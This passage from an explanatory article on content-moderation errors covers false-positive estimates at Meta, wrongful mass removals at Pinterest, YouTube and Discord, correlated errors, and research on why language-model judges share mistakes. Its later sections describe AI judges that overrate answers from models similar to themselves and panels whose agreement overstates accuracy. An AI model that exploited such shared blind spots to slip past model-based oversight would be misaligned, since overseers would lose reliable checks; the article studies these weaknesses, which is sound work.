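Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, which it calls false positive volume and charts on its *Cross-Policy Data* page. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* put the third-quarter counts at upwards of 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's written summary of that quarter gives only percentages, but the counts are consistent with them. At the stated precision, the counts imply roughly 490 million removals or more. Meta said it had removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced. Together, the two counts come to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

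### What the average leaves out

An overall precision figure mostly reflects whatever a platform removes most often. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose Meta removes 300 million pieces of spam, 93% of them correctly, and 5 million posts for violence, only half of them correctly (these error rates are invented). Its overall precision would be 92.3%. If every removal for violence had been correct, it would be 93.1%.

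Meta avoids this problem in its own count of false positives by measuring precision separately for each type of harm and then adding up the mistakes. If it published those separate figures, users would learn much more about the accusations that can make them lose an account immediately. The most important of these accusations is child sexual exploitation. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of such content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). If 1% of those actions were mistakes, 332,000 pieces of innocent content would have been affected. Precision may well be higher than average for this category, because many of the files presumably match known images, but users can't confirm that from the overall figure.

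The precision figure also applies to individual pieces of content, whereas a suspension affects a whole account, which can hold thousands of posts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in ten million innocent posts for a violation that leads to immediate suspension. Someone who posts 1,000 times would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly suspended. Meta has about 3.5 billion users, according to Social Media Today, so if each of them posted that much, around 350,000 innocent people would lose their accounts. This estimate assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they often aren't.

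Suspensions over links to other accounts or bot-like behaviour may leave no removed content for the sample. Meta also says its precision figure covers only "the majority" of its enforcement actions.

Precision also leaves out the violations that a monitor misses. In the Bluesky study, human annotators identified 27 harmful posts, and the network's moderation service had labelled only 6 of them. A service could have perfect precision and still miss most harmful posts. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes European Union rules for reporting the accuracy, precision and recall of platforms' automated removals. To measure recall, which is another name for the detection rate, a platform has to look for violations among the posts it left up. This is much harder than checking the ones it took down.

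### How an average hides a burst

Readers can learn little about a short failure from a quarterly figure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period." Meta did not say how long that was, what kind of content was involved or whether anyone lost an account.

The public learned of the bug because Meta chose to mention it. Suppose the bug doubled wrongful removals for three days, from the third quarter's average of about 570,000 a day. That would have added around 1.7 million mistakes. But if precision for the quarter would otherwise have been 90%, the bug would have lowered it only to about 89.7%, which still rounds to 90%.

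A wave of wrongful suspensions like those of 2025 would be even harder to spot in Meta's quarterly figure. Even if Meta counted each suspension as one removal, 10,000 extra mistakes would lower the figure by about two thousandths of a percentage point.

Daily or weekly figures for each type of violation would make bursts easier to see, but Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly public reports in 2026. It still breaks the data down by quarter.

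### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

Suppose the platform in the million-account example raises its threshold. The number of innocent accounts flagged falls from 1,000 to 100, but the monitor now catches 70 violators instead of 95. Precision rises from 9% to 41%. The change spares 900 innocent accounts but misses 25 more violators, so it is worthwhile only if missing one violator is less bad than 36 wrongful suspensions.

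*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, puts this trade-off into a formula:

cost = (1 − b) × f + b × λ × m

Here m is the share of violations that the model misses, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error when no more than 5% of the content was harmful. Gemma-2-9B did best only when harmful content was common and a miss was much worse than a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, did best in most other conditions.

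Choosing λ is the difficult part. Missing someone who is abusing a child can be far worse than suspending 36 innocent people, which is a reason for a low threshold. But a false accusation of child abuse also does much more damage than a false accusation of spamming, so λ does not necessarily rise as much as the severity of the offence. It also depends on what the platform does after an account is flagged, since a false alarm that takes a reviewer a minute to clear does much less harm than one that makes a user lose their account.

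Content moderation scholar Evelyn Douek, quoted in Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022), argues that moderation will always involve error, and that the useful questions are how much error is reasonable and which kinds are preferable. In practice, the platform decides both without giving a say to the users it might wrongly suspend or the people who might be harmed by violators it misses.

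### What happened when Meta loosened its enforcement

Meta made an unusually public choice of this kind in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, that Meta would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones, and that filters would need much higher confidence to remove anything. In a video transcribed by Hendrix (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, he said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

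Meta then raised thresholds, turned off some overly error-prone systems while it worked on them, gave other classifiers more signals, and in some cases required several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta did not explain how it calculated this, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025).

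Social Media Today and the digital rights organisation SMEX both objected, reasonably, that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same two quarters, according to Engadget, and if removals halve while precision (the share of removals that are correct) stays the same, mistakes halve too. Comparing precision would avoid this problem, because precision does not change merely because the number of removals does. But Meta's December 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks and the later figures may include them, so comparing the two does not show how much more accurate Meta became.

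The other half of the trade-off is the harmful content that stayed up. Meta tracks this with prevalence, an estimate of how often violating content appears on its platforms. Its figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook are the most informative:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
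| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the loosening did not necessarily triple the amount of violent content. The new labelling in the third quarter of 2025 makes earlier and later figures hard to compare, and Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. Meta's own explanation for the first two increases is better evidence. Meta attributed the second directly to its attempts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken further measures to limit the effect.

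The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta blamed on a spike in March. Meta said prevalence stayed largely the same for most other violations.

Outside groups found larger effects in narrower areas. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled from the six months before the change to the six months after it, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both could be true, because threats against 100 politicians could rise sharply without affecting the platform-wide average. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of Meta's change from that of a divisive new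 presidency that began the same month.

Meta's reply also has a weakness, because the company relaxed its rules on hateful conduct at the same time as its enforcement, and prevalence counts only content that breaks the current rules. Newly allowed posts would therefore not have counted, however many there were.

The same problem affects the number of removals. Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. In July 2026, an Australian royal commission asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation. He said he did not know and did not want to speculate. Narrower rules, fewer filters and higher thresholds could each explain part of the drop.

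Good agreed that Meta may leave up violating content because nobody reports it. Relying on reports also fails if Meta doesn't act on them. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that Instagram did not remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content that the League's researchers reported, although the League and Meta may disagree about which posts broke the rules.

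A better monitor can both miss fewer violations and remove fewer innocent posts. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models. Facebook's overall precision was about 91% at the end of that period, slightly better than the "more than 90%" of the previous autumn. Meta has not published precision for nudity alone, so the models may also have removed more innocent pictures.

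## How one mistake spreads to thousands of accounts

The estimate that 350,000 innocent people might lose their accounts assumed that a mistake about one post does not make a mistake about the next more likely. Real monitors make correlated errors, which tend to occur together because they share a cause. The same model or rule may judge every case, a database of known harmful files may include a harmless one, or the platform may penalize other accounts it believes are connected to a penalized one.

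### One model judging every case

If a company has 15,000 reviewers, each will judge uploads slightly differently. If one of them thinks a cross-stitch pattern looks obscene, most of the others will disagree, so the mistake only affects uploads in that reviewer's queue. A classifier applies the same learned patterns and threshold to every upload. If it scores one innocent cross-stitch picture above the threshold, it will probably do the same to thousands of similar ones.

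Human reviewers share a rulebook and training, so they are not fully independent of one another. But they still apply the same instruction less consistently than software, which applies it almost identically every time.

Even if the model itself is fine, a threshold set too low or an ordinary bug can do the same damage, because every case passes through it. Meta's age verification fault was one example. YouTube had also confirmed bugs that removed videos and whole channels, according to TweakTown's *YouTube confirms its latest update mistakenly removed videos and deleted channels*. One user said there was no way to appeal.

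Shared mistakes also weaken the strike system. Increasing the penalty with each strike makes sense if each strike is new evidence about the user. But if a classifier misreads an artist's style, she can collect three strikes by posting similar drawings every week, and the platform then treats one flaw in its model as three offences.

### How correlation changes the number of mistakes

Suppose a monitor makes N decisions and gets each one wrong with probability p. On average it makes Np mistakes, whether or not they are correlated. Correlation affects how far the actual number strays from that average. If r is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, then

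variance of the number of mistakes = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Each of the N decisions adds a variance of p × (1 − p), plus a covariance of r × p × (1 − p) with each of the other N − 1 decisions. Adding these up gives the formula. The square root of the total variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of mistakes typically falls from its average.

A monitor that makes a million decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong will make an average of 1,000 mistakes a day. The values of r below are invented.

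| Correlation r | Standard deviation of daily mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 32 |
| 0.00001 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 318 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,161 |

Suppose a monitor makes a million decisions a day and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 95% of days will bring between 940 and 1,060 mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation is as large as the average, about 1,000 mistakes. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by comparing individual cases, because if one decision is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. This small correlation has a large effect on the daily total because a million decisions form almost 500 billion pairs.

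This average and standard deviation could come from 99 days with 900 mistakes each followed by one day with 10,900, or from a daily coin toss between no mistakes and 2,000. A platform therefore cannot use the formula alone to predict how bad its worst day will be. The formula also treats every pair of decisions as equally correlated, but mistakes about two quilts are far more likely to occur together than mistakes about a quilt and a phishing message.

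### A wrong entry in a match database

Similarity matching is designed to apply one decision to every copy. When YouTube automatically removes a re-upload, for example, it gives the same removal reason as for the original where it can. Pinterest users save the same image repeatedly, so one image can appear in a great many Pins. Pinterest calls a removal "hybrid" when a person decides that a Pin breaks a rule and software applies that decision to matching Pins.

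In the second quarter of 2021, Pinterest removed 1,238,782 Pins under its policy on harassment and criticism. They contained only 7,238 distinct images. The company then found that it had misjudged a "small handful" of those images and so wrongly removed more than 990,000 matching Pins. It reinstated them and said it had improved the process. It did not describe the images or say how long the Pins had been missing.

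So about 80% of the Pins that Pinterest removed under that policy that quarter did not violate it. But if "a small handful" means five, and the other decisions were right, Pinterest judged more than 99.9% of the images correctly. An auditor would have found almost perfect precision by sampling images, but only about 20% by sampling Pins.

Pinterest defines a hybrid removal as one that starts with a human decision, so a person probably made the original mistakes and software repeated them. Social Media Today instead took the episode as a sign of what happens when automated systems lack human judgement. Pinterest also acknowledged that matching may be unsuitable when the same image might be allowed in other situations. In harassment cases, for example, a photo that one user posts to mock somebody may be an ordinary portrait on another user's board.

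This error mainly affected Pins. Pinterest deactivated 292 accounts for harassment in that quarter, about half as many as in the quarter before, so there is no sign that the error caused a wave of suspensions. Accounts are more exposed when the accusation is child sexual exploitation. In the third quarter of 2021, Pinterest removed 262,164 Pins under that policy, more than 99% of them by hybrid tools, and deactivated 28,289 accounts. It received 5,718 account appeals and reinstated 4,305 accounts. Some of those deactivations may have been correct, because Pinterest sometimes reinstates people to give them another chance, and it did not say how many cases involved a wrong match. But on any platform that suspends accounts over a single match, one wrong entry could lead to the suspension of everyone who had saved the image.

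Meta made a similar mistake when it wrongly added a cartoon to one of its Media Matching Service banks, the databases of images it checks posts against. A Facebook user in Colombia had posted the cartoon in September 2020. It showed police officers beating someone and was drawn in the style of the national police crest. According to the Oversight Board, Meta removed the post 16 months later because it matched the image in the bank. Some banks scan existing posts as well as new uploads, so a new entry can affect posts from years earlier.

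215 users appealed against the removal of the cartoon, and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored only one copy. The cartoon's presence in the bank had caused the error, and Meta left it there until the case reached the Board.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes several ways to catch such entries. Automated alerts look for spikes in appeals across most banks. Some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers can then move an innocent image to an "ignore" bank to protect it from future removal. Meta planned to introduce these measures gradually because no single team was responsible for all the banks. It declined to publish the banks'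 error rates broken down by policy, arguing that they could confuse people without more context.

A shared database can also spread a mistake from one company to another. Pinterest, for example, uses PhotoDNA with a shared industry list. Someone could lose accounts on several services because of a wrong entry in such a list, although none of the companies has attributed a wave of suspensions to such an error.

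### Penalties that pass between linked accounts

Banned users often come back under another name, so YouTube bars them from having any other channel. PPC Land reported that the ban also covers channels in which the person repeatedly or prominently appears. YouTube therefore has to work out which channels belong to whom. If it links a channel to the wrong person, it penalizes the channel's owner for someone else's alleged violation.

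This appears to have happened in early November 2025 to Enderman, who makes videos about exploring Windows and had about 390,000 subscribers. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports that YouTube terminated Enderman's second channel, Andrew, on the grounds that it was linked to a channel with three copyright strikes. Enderman knew of no connection to that channel and posted a video on 3 November titled "My channel is getting terminated". The main channel was taken down too. Enderman blamed AI acting alone, but SlashGear could not tell from the video whether a person had reviewed the case.

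Scrachit Gaming, with 402,000 subscribers, lost its channel over an alleged link to the same banned channel. On 4 November another technology YouTuber, ThioJoe, asked YouTube why it was banning so many channels for supposed associations with "random Japanese channels". He called it a "P0-level bug", meaning one that engineers should fix first. Botcrawl's *YouTube's AI crackdown is hitting creators worldwide with random terminations* relayed his post and reported that dozens of smaller creators had described similar experiences. It also suggested that shared VPNs might be to blame. A VPN routes many customers' traffic through the same addresses, so strangers can seem to be using one connection. YouTube has not confirmed any explanation for the links.

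YouTube's support team restored Scrachit Gaming the day its owner complained, and the team said it had followed up with other affected creators. It also reinstated Enderman's channels, including the second one.

YouTube denied that automation had decided these terminations. *YouTube responds to mass channel bans and moderation concerns* (Bennett, 2025) quotes much of the longer statement the company issued on 13 November. YouTube said staff had spent the past week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned, outside the normal process. They had upheld the "vast majority" of the terminations, overturned "only a handful of nuanced cases" and found "no bugs or known issues". It added that screenshots of a Help Center message, which some users had been sharing, concerned a fault it had resolved in October 2024.

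Even if the denial about automation is true, software could have played a large part. YouTube uses both software and people to find related channels, so software could have proposed the false link and a person could have approved it. Watching the videos might not have helped that reviewer, because innocent videos do not show who owns a channel. The finding of no bugs does not rule out false links either, because a system that links accounts through shared technical signals will sometimes connect strangers even when it works as intended.

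The review is better evidence about the other complaints. The upheld cases that YouTube described involved mass uploads of low-value videos, content scraped from others, attempts to lure viewers off the platform, and shocking violence at the end of cartoons. Many people who publicly protested their innocence may therefore have broken the rules. But none of YouTube's examples involved a link to someone else's channel. PPC Land's timeline also suggests that the review began around 6 November, so it may not have counted channels that YouTube had already restored. And because the review covered people who had complained on social media, it can't provide an error rate for terminations in general.

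A suspension can be wrongful even when the system correctly links two accounts to the same person. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* described a creator who lost a channel with more than 100,000 subscribers over a comment they had written from a different account when they were 13. YouTube apologised and called the ban a mistake.

The November cases came during a year of very large purges. YouTube terminated 7,456,811 channels from July to September 2025, 93% of them for spam, deceptive practices and scams, according to Clownfish TV's *YouTube blames Southeast Asia scammers for purging over 7 million accounts*. On 11 December, when the year's total stood at over 12 million, YouTube's support team said YouTube had terminated 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods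 after 12m+ accounts deleted* quoted the team blaming the latest rise largely on one financial scam from Southeast Asia.

Comparisons with earlier years are rough because in the second quarter of 2025 YouTube began counting each channel only once per period, however many violations it has. The totals also exclude copyright removals, so terminations like Enderman's may not appear in them. They still help explain why YouTube acts on groups of channels. Its support team noted that one scammer can have hundreds of channels, and removing only one would leave the rest running.

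*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Google researchers Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that targets accounts in clusters. One component groups accounts that seem to share an operator, using signals such as when they are active and how they use the platform's programming interfaces. Another looks for mass-produced AI content. The system targets a cluster when a certain percentage of its channels show that pattern. Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) reported that the system had removed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels. Google has not confirmed that the platform was YouTube.

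Mathur and colleagues present the cluster requirement as a safeguard for individual creators experimenting with AI tools. It probably does protect people whose accounts stand alone. But if the system wrongly places an innocent channel in a cluster, the other channels' behaviour becomes evidence against it. Outlook Respawn suggested that podcast networks, children's media companies and other businesses with several channims might be at risk because they often share templates and publishing schedules. Google's paper reports that fewer than 1% of the system's decisions were overturned, but that figure would not include innocent owners who never appealed or whose appeals failed.

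YouTube has since begun testing a slower penalty for some spam violations. According to *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026), owners get 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos, or can delete their whole library and keep their subscribers. This would help someone who had misunderstood a rule, but would do much less for someone like Enderman, who had no offending video to delete.

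### Whether many different monitors would be safer

One apparent solution is to have different systems judge different cases. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm instead, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture." The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate public one. In some cases, each firm prefers the public algorithm whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people on average if both used their own. Two independent rankings can contain more information than one shared ranking, even if the shared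 one is more accurate.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of outcome homogenization, the extent to which separate systems reject the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes their work as support for the idea that systems are more likely to reject the same people when they share components, such as the same pre-trained model. If one system misjudges someone, others built from the same components may misjudge them too.

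Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that a shared hiring algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, although they may be a different ten. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) found that more correlated rankings make outcomes more efficient, but that inequality may grow if the correlation is higher for some groups than for others.

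These results do not transfer easily to suspensions, because platforms have no fixed number of accounts to give out. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that monoculture would leave more people jobless if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but they reject this model of hiring because it makes the number of jobs depend on the algorithms. The model fits moderation fairly well, since a monitor can suspend every account above its threshold or none.

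Suppose that three platforms each wrongly suspend one innocent user in 1,000, and that everyone uses all three. If the platforms' mistakes are independent, about three people in 1,000 lose an account, but only one in a billion loses all three. If the platforms share a monitor that judges each person the same way everywhere, one person in 1,000 loses all three. The total number of wrongful suspensions is the same in both cases. Sharing a monitor is worse if losing all three accounts does more than three times as much harm as losing one, which is plausible for people who could otherwise have reached their customers or friends on another platform.

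The better argument for a single rule is that it is consistent and a company can correct it once for everyone. Two users who post the same picture should get the same result, which they might not if different reviewers judged them. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination and other faults might be easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces the results directly than when they emerge from many interacting algorithms. Using several monitors would not necessarily prevent shared mistakes, since different AI models often get the same cases wrong.

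Because the errors shared a cause, Pinterest had to find only a handful of bad decisions to identify more than 990,000 wrongly removed Pins. If reviewers had made 990,000 unrelated mistakes, Pinterest would have had to find each one. But somebody has to notice the shared cause first. Meta could have used the same approach with the Colombian cartoon, but it didn't while more than 200 users won their appeals one by one.

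## Why a second check can fail

A mistake that a monitor repeats thousands of times does much less damage if someone catches it before users lose their accounts. Platforms often rely on a second check, in which a person or another model reviews the flagged case and confirms or clears it. This check can fail if the platform skips it or ignores its result, or if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the monitor or trusts the flag over their own judgement.

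### The accounts that Discord cleared but kept banned

Discord checks uploaded images by similarity matching, which the company acknowledges can produce false positives. It says a member of its Trust and Safety team always reviews a flagged image before the company takes any action. In the meantime, the software is supposed to pause the user's uploads, but in 2026 a bug made it ban the account instead. Reviewers then cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans, according to the company's statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*.

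| Stage | Intended state | State with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| An image resembles known harmful material | Uploads paused, account open | Account banned |
| A reviewer examines the image | Uploads still paused | Account still banned |
| The reviewer clears the account | Uploads resume | Account still banned |
| The following weeks | Normal use | Account still banned |

Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* described it as hard to imagine that a reviewer would decide a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. According to Discord, reviewers correctly decided against bans, but a bug kept the software from carrying out their decisions. The bug would have done the same damage whether the flags came from similarity matching, a classifier or a language model.

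Discord said the bug affected around 8,200 accounts from May until the week before its 7 July statement, and 200 more over the following weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the first figure at about 8,000, so the total is about 8,200 or 8,400. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected roughly one in 24,000 of them.

Users noticed the problem before the company did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) quotes The Verge on a wave of complaints in the week before the statement. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports one user's claim that Discord permanently suspended them for alleged child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot. Others had posted images of chessboards and game textures.

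Vishnevskiy attributed only the weekend's 200 bans to grid-like images and the rest of the 8,000 to "other benign images", though much of the coverage implied that Discord had banned everyone over pictures of grids. His figures also suggest that the weekend was not unusually bad. Even if the bug began on 1 May, it hit an average of about 125 accounts a day, compared with about 100 a day that weekend. The bug probably came to light because 200 people had lost their accounts for the same strange reason and could see a pattern. The thousands banned before them may have had no obvious way to tell that they shared a problem.

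Discord could have found the bug much earlier by comparing the list of accounts that reviewers had cleared with the list of accounts that were still banned. An account should not appear on both unless Discord had banned it for some other reason. Making this comparison would not have required anyone to look at an image or know that there was a bug. If the bans were spread evenly, a daily comparison would have turned up more than a hundred accounts for each day of completed reviews.

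A second comparison, between bans and pending reviews, could have revealed the bug even sooner. If a person always reviews flagged content before Discord acts, no account should be banned over a match while its review is pending. An audit of the reviewers' accuracy would have missed the bug because their decisions were correct. Discord admitted it should have caught the problem earlier and said it was working on better safeguards, but did not describe them.

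### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Carrying out the reviewer's decision helps only if that decision is right. Suppose that a monitor and a reviewer each misjudge a share p of innocent accounts, and that r is the correlation between their errors. Then

probability that both err = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and only p² remains. The other term is the covariance from the formula for a monitor's daily mistakes. It equals r times the product of the two errors' standard deviations, each of which is √(p × (1 − p)).

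If the monitor and the second check each wrongly flag 10% of innocent accounts, they both flag the same 1% of innocent accounts when their errors are independent, but 6.4% when the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The table applies these rates to 10,000 innocent accounts, of which the monitor wrongly flags 1,000.

| Correlation r | Probability that both err | False flags the reviewer confirms | False flags the reviewer clears |
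|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 280 | 720 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 460 | 540 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 640 | 360 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 0 |

The reviewer is right about 90% of innocent accounts in every row. But a reviewer mostly sees cases the monitor flagged, and when r is 0.6, this reviewer corrects only 36% of the monitor's false positives.

Human reviewers may not be independent of the monitor they check. Meta's classifiers learn from its reviewers' decisions, so reviewers who check a flag may repeat the mistake that caused it. Reviewers and the monitor may also rely on the same misleading evidence, such as the signals that falsely linked two YouTube channels.

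### How often language models err together

A language model that reviews another model's decision may repeat its mistakes, even if the two come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using existing answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

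When two models both got a question wrong on the smaller leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for these similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

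The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not mean that r is 0.6, because r depends on how often the models are wrong about the same questions. If reviewers can only answer "violating" or "not violating", each case has only one wrong answer, so two reviewers who are both wrong will always agree, even if their errors are independent.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and people rated 450 of them. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their departures from the human ratings was about 0.65. Some of these departures may not be errors, because people can reasonably disagree about who suits a job.

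In the same study, some models also judged other models' answers. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. An AI reviewer could confirm a false flag for the same reason, and a monitor could overlook mistakes by a model from the same developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this bias more closely. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

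error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. For yes-or-no decisions by two reviewers with the same error rate, error consistency equals r. If both are right 90% of the time and r is 0.6, they will be right or wrong together on 92.8% of cases, compared with 82% if r were 0. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

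Nine models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

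In another experiment, the researchers trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two models made different mistakes, which suggests that a second model is most useful when it knows something the first does not. But across the 130 models the researchers compared, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish that it caused the judges' bias.

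### What newer models show

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar result. With p at 8% and r at 0.56, two judges both err on 4.8% of cases, about 7.4 times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent.

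On 300 response pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to moderation, the three models averaged 71% accuracy and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. An r of 0.6 is therefore realistic for some pairs of AI reviewers, although these models were comparing two responses, not deciding whether to suspend an account.

Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. If a benchmark labels the worse response as better, every judge that picks the better one will be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly changing up to 10% of the labels, which barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would matter less for them than for models that are wrong only 8% of the time.

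Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help much. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, a common estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The denominator is the factor that increased the variance of a monitor's daily mistakes in the previous section's formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6 independent judges.

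All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only about 91% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But borderline cases are also common in moderation.

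*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes another panel that did worse than its best member. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

People's mistakes may be more independent of one another than AI models' mistakes are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research cited in the paper typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 among human forecasters. That research did not use the same questions, though, and a surprising event can cause any group of forecasters, human or AI, to be wrong together.

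### When a different reviewer helps

The correlation can be low, but a more independent reviewer can still be worse if it is inaccurate enough. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a leading model and a smaller open-weight model (one that anyone can download) had a correlation of 0.07 on the general benchmark. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

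Models used as moderators can also make opposite mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content. If their errors were independent, a platform that acted only when both models flagged something would act on 8.5% of harmless content but only 42% of harmful content. OLMo would correct many of Llama's false alarms mainly because it flags much less content.

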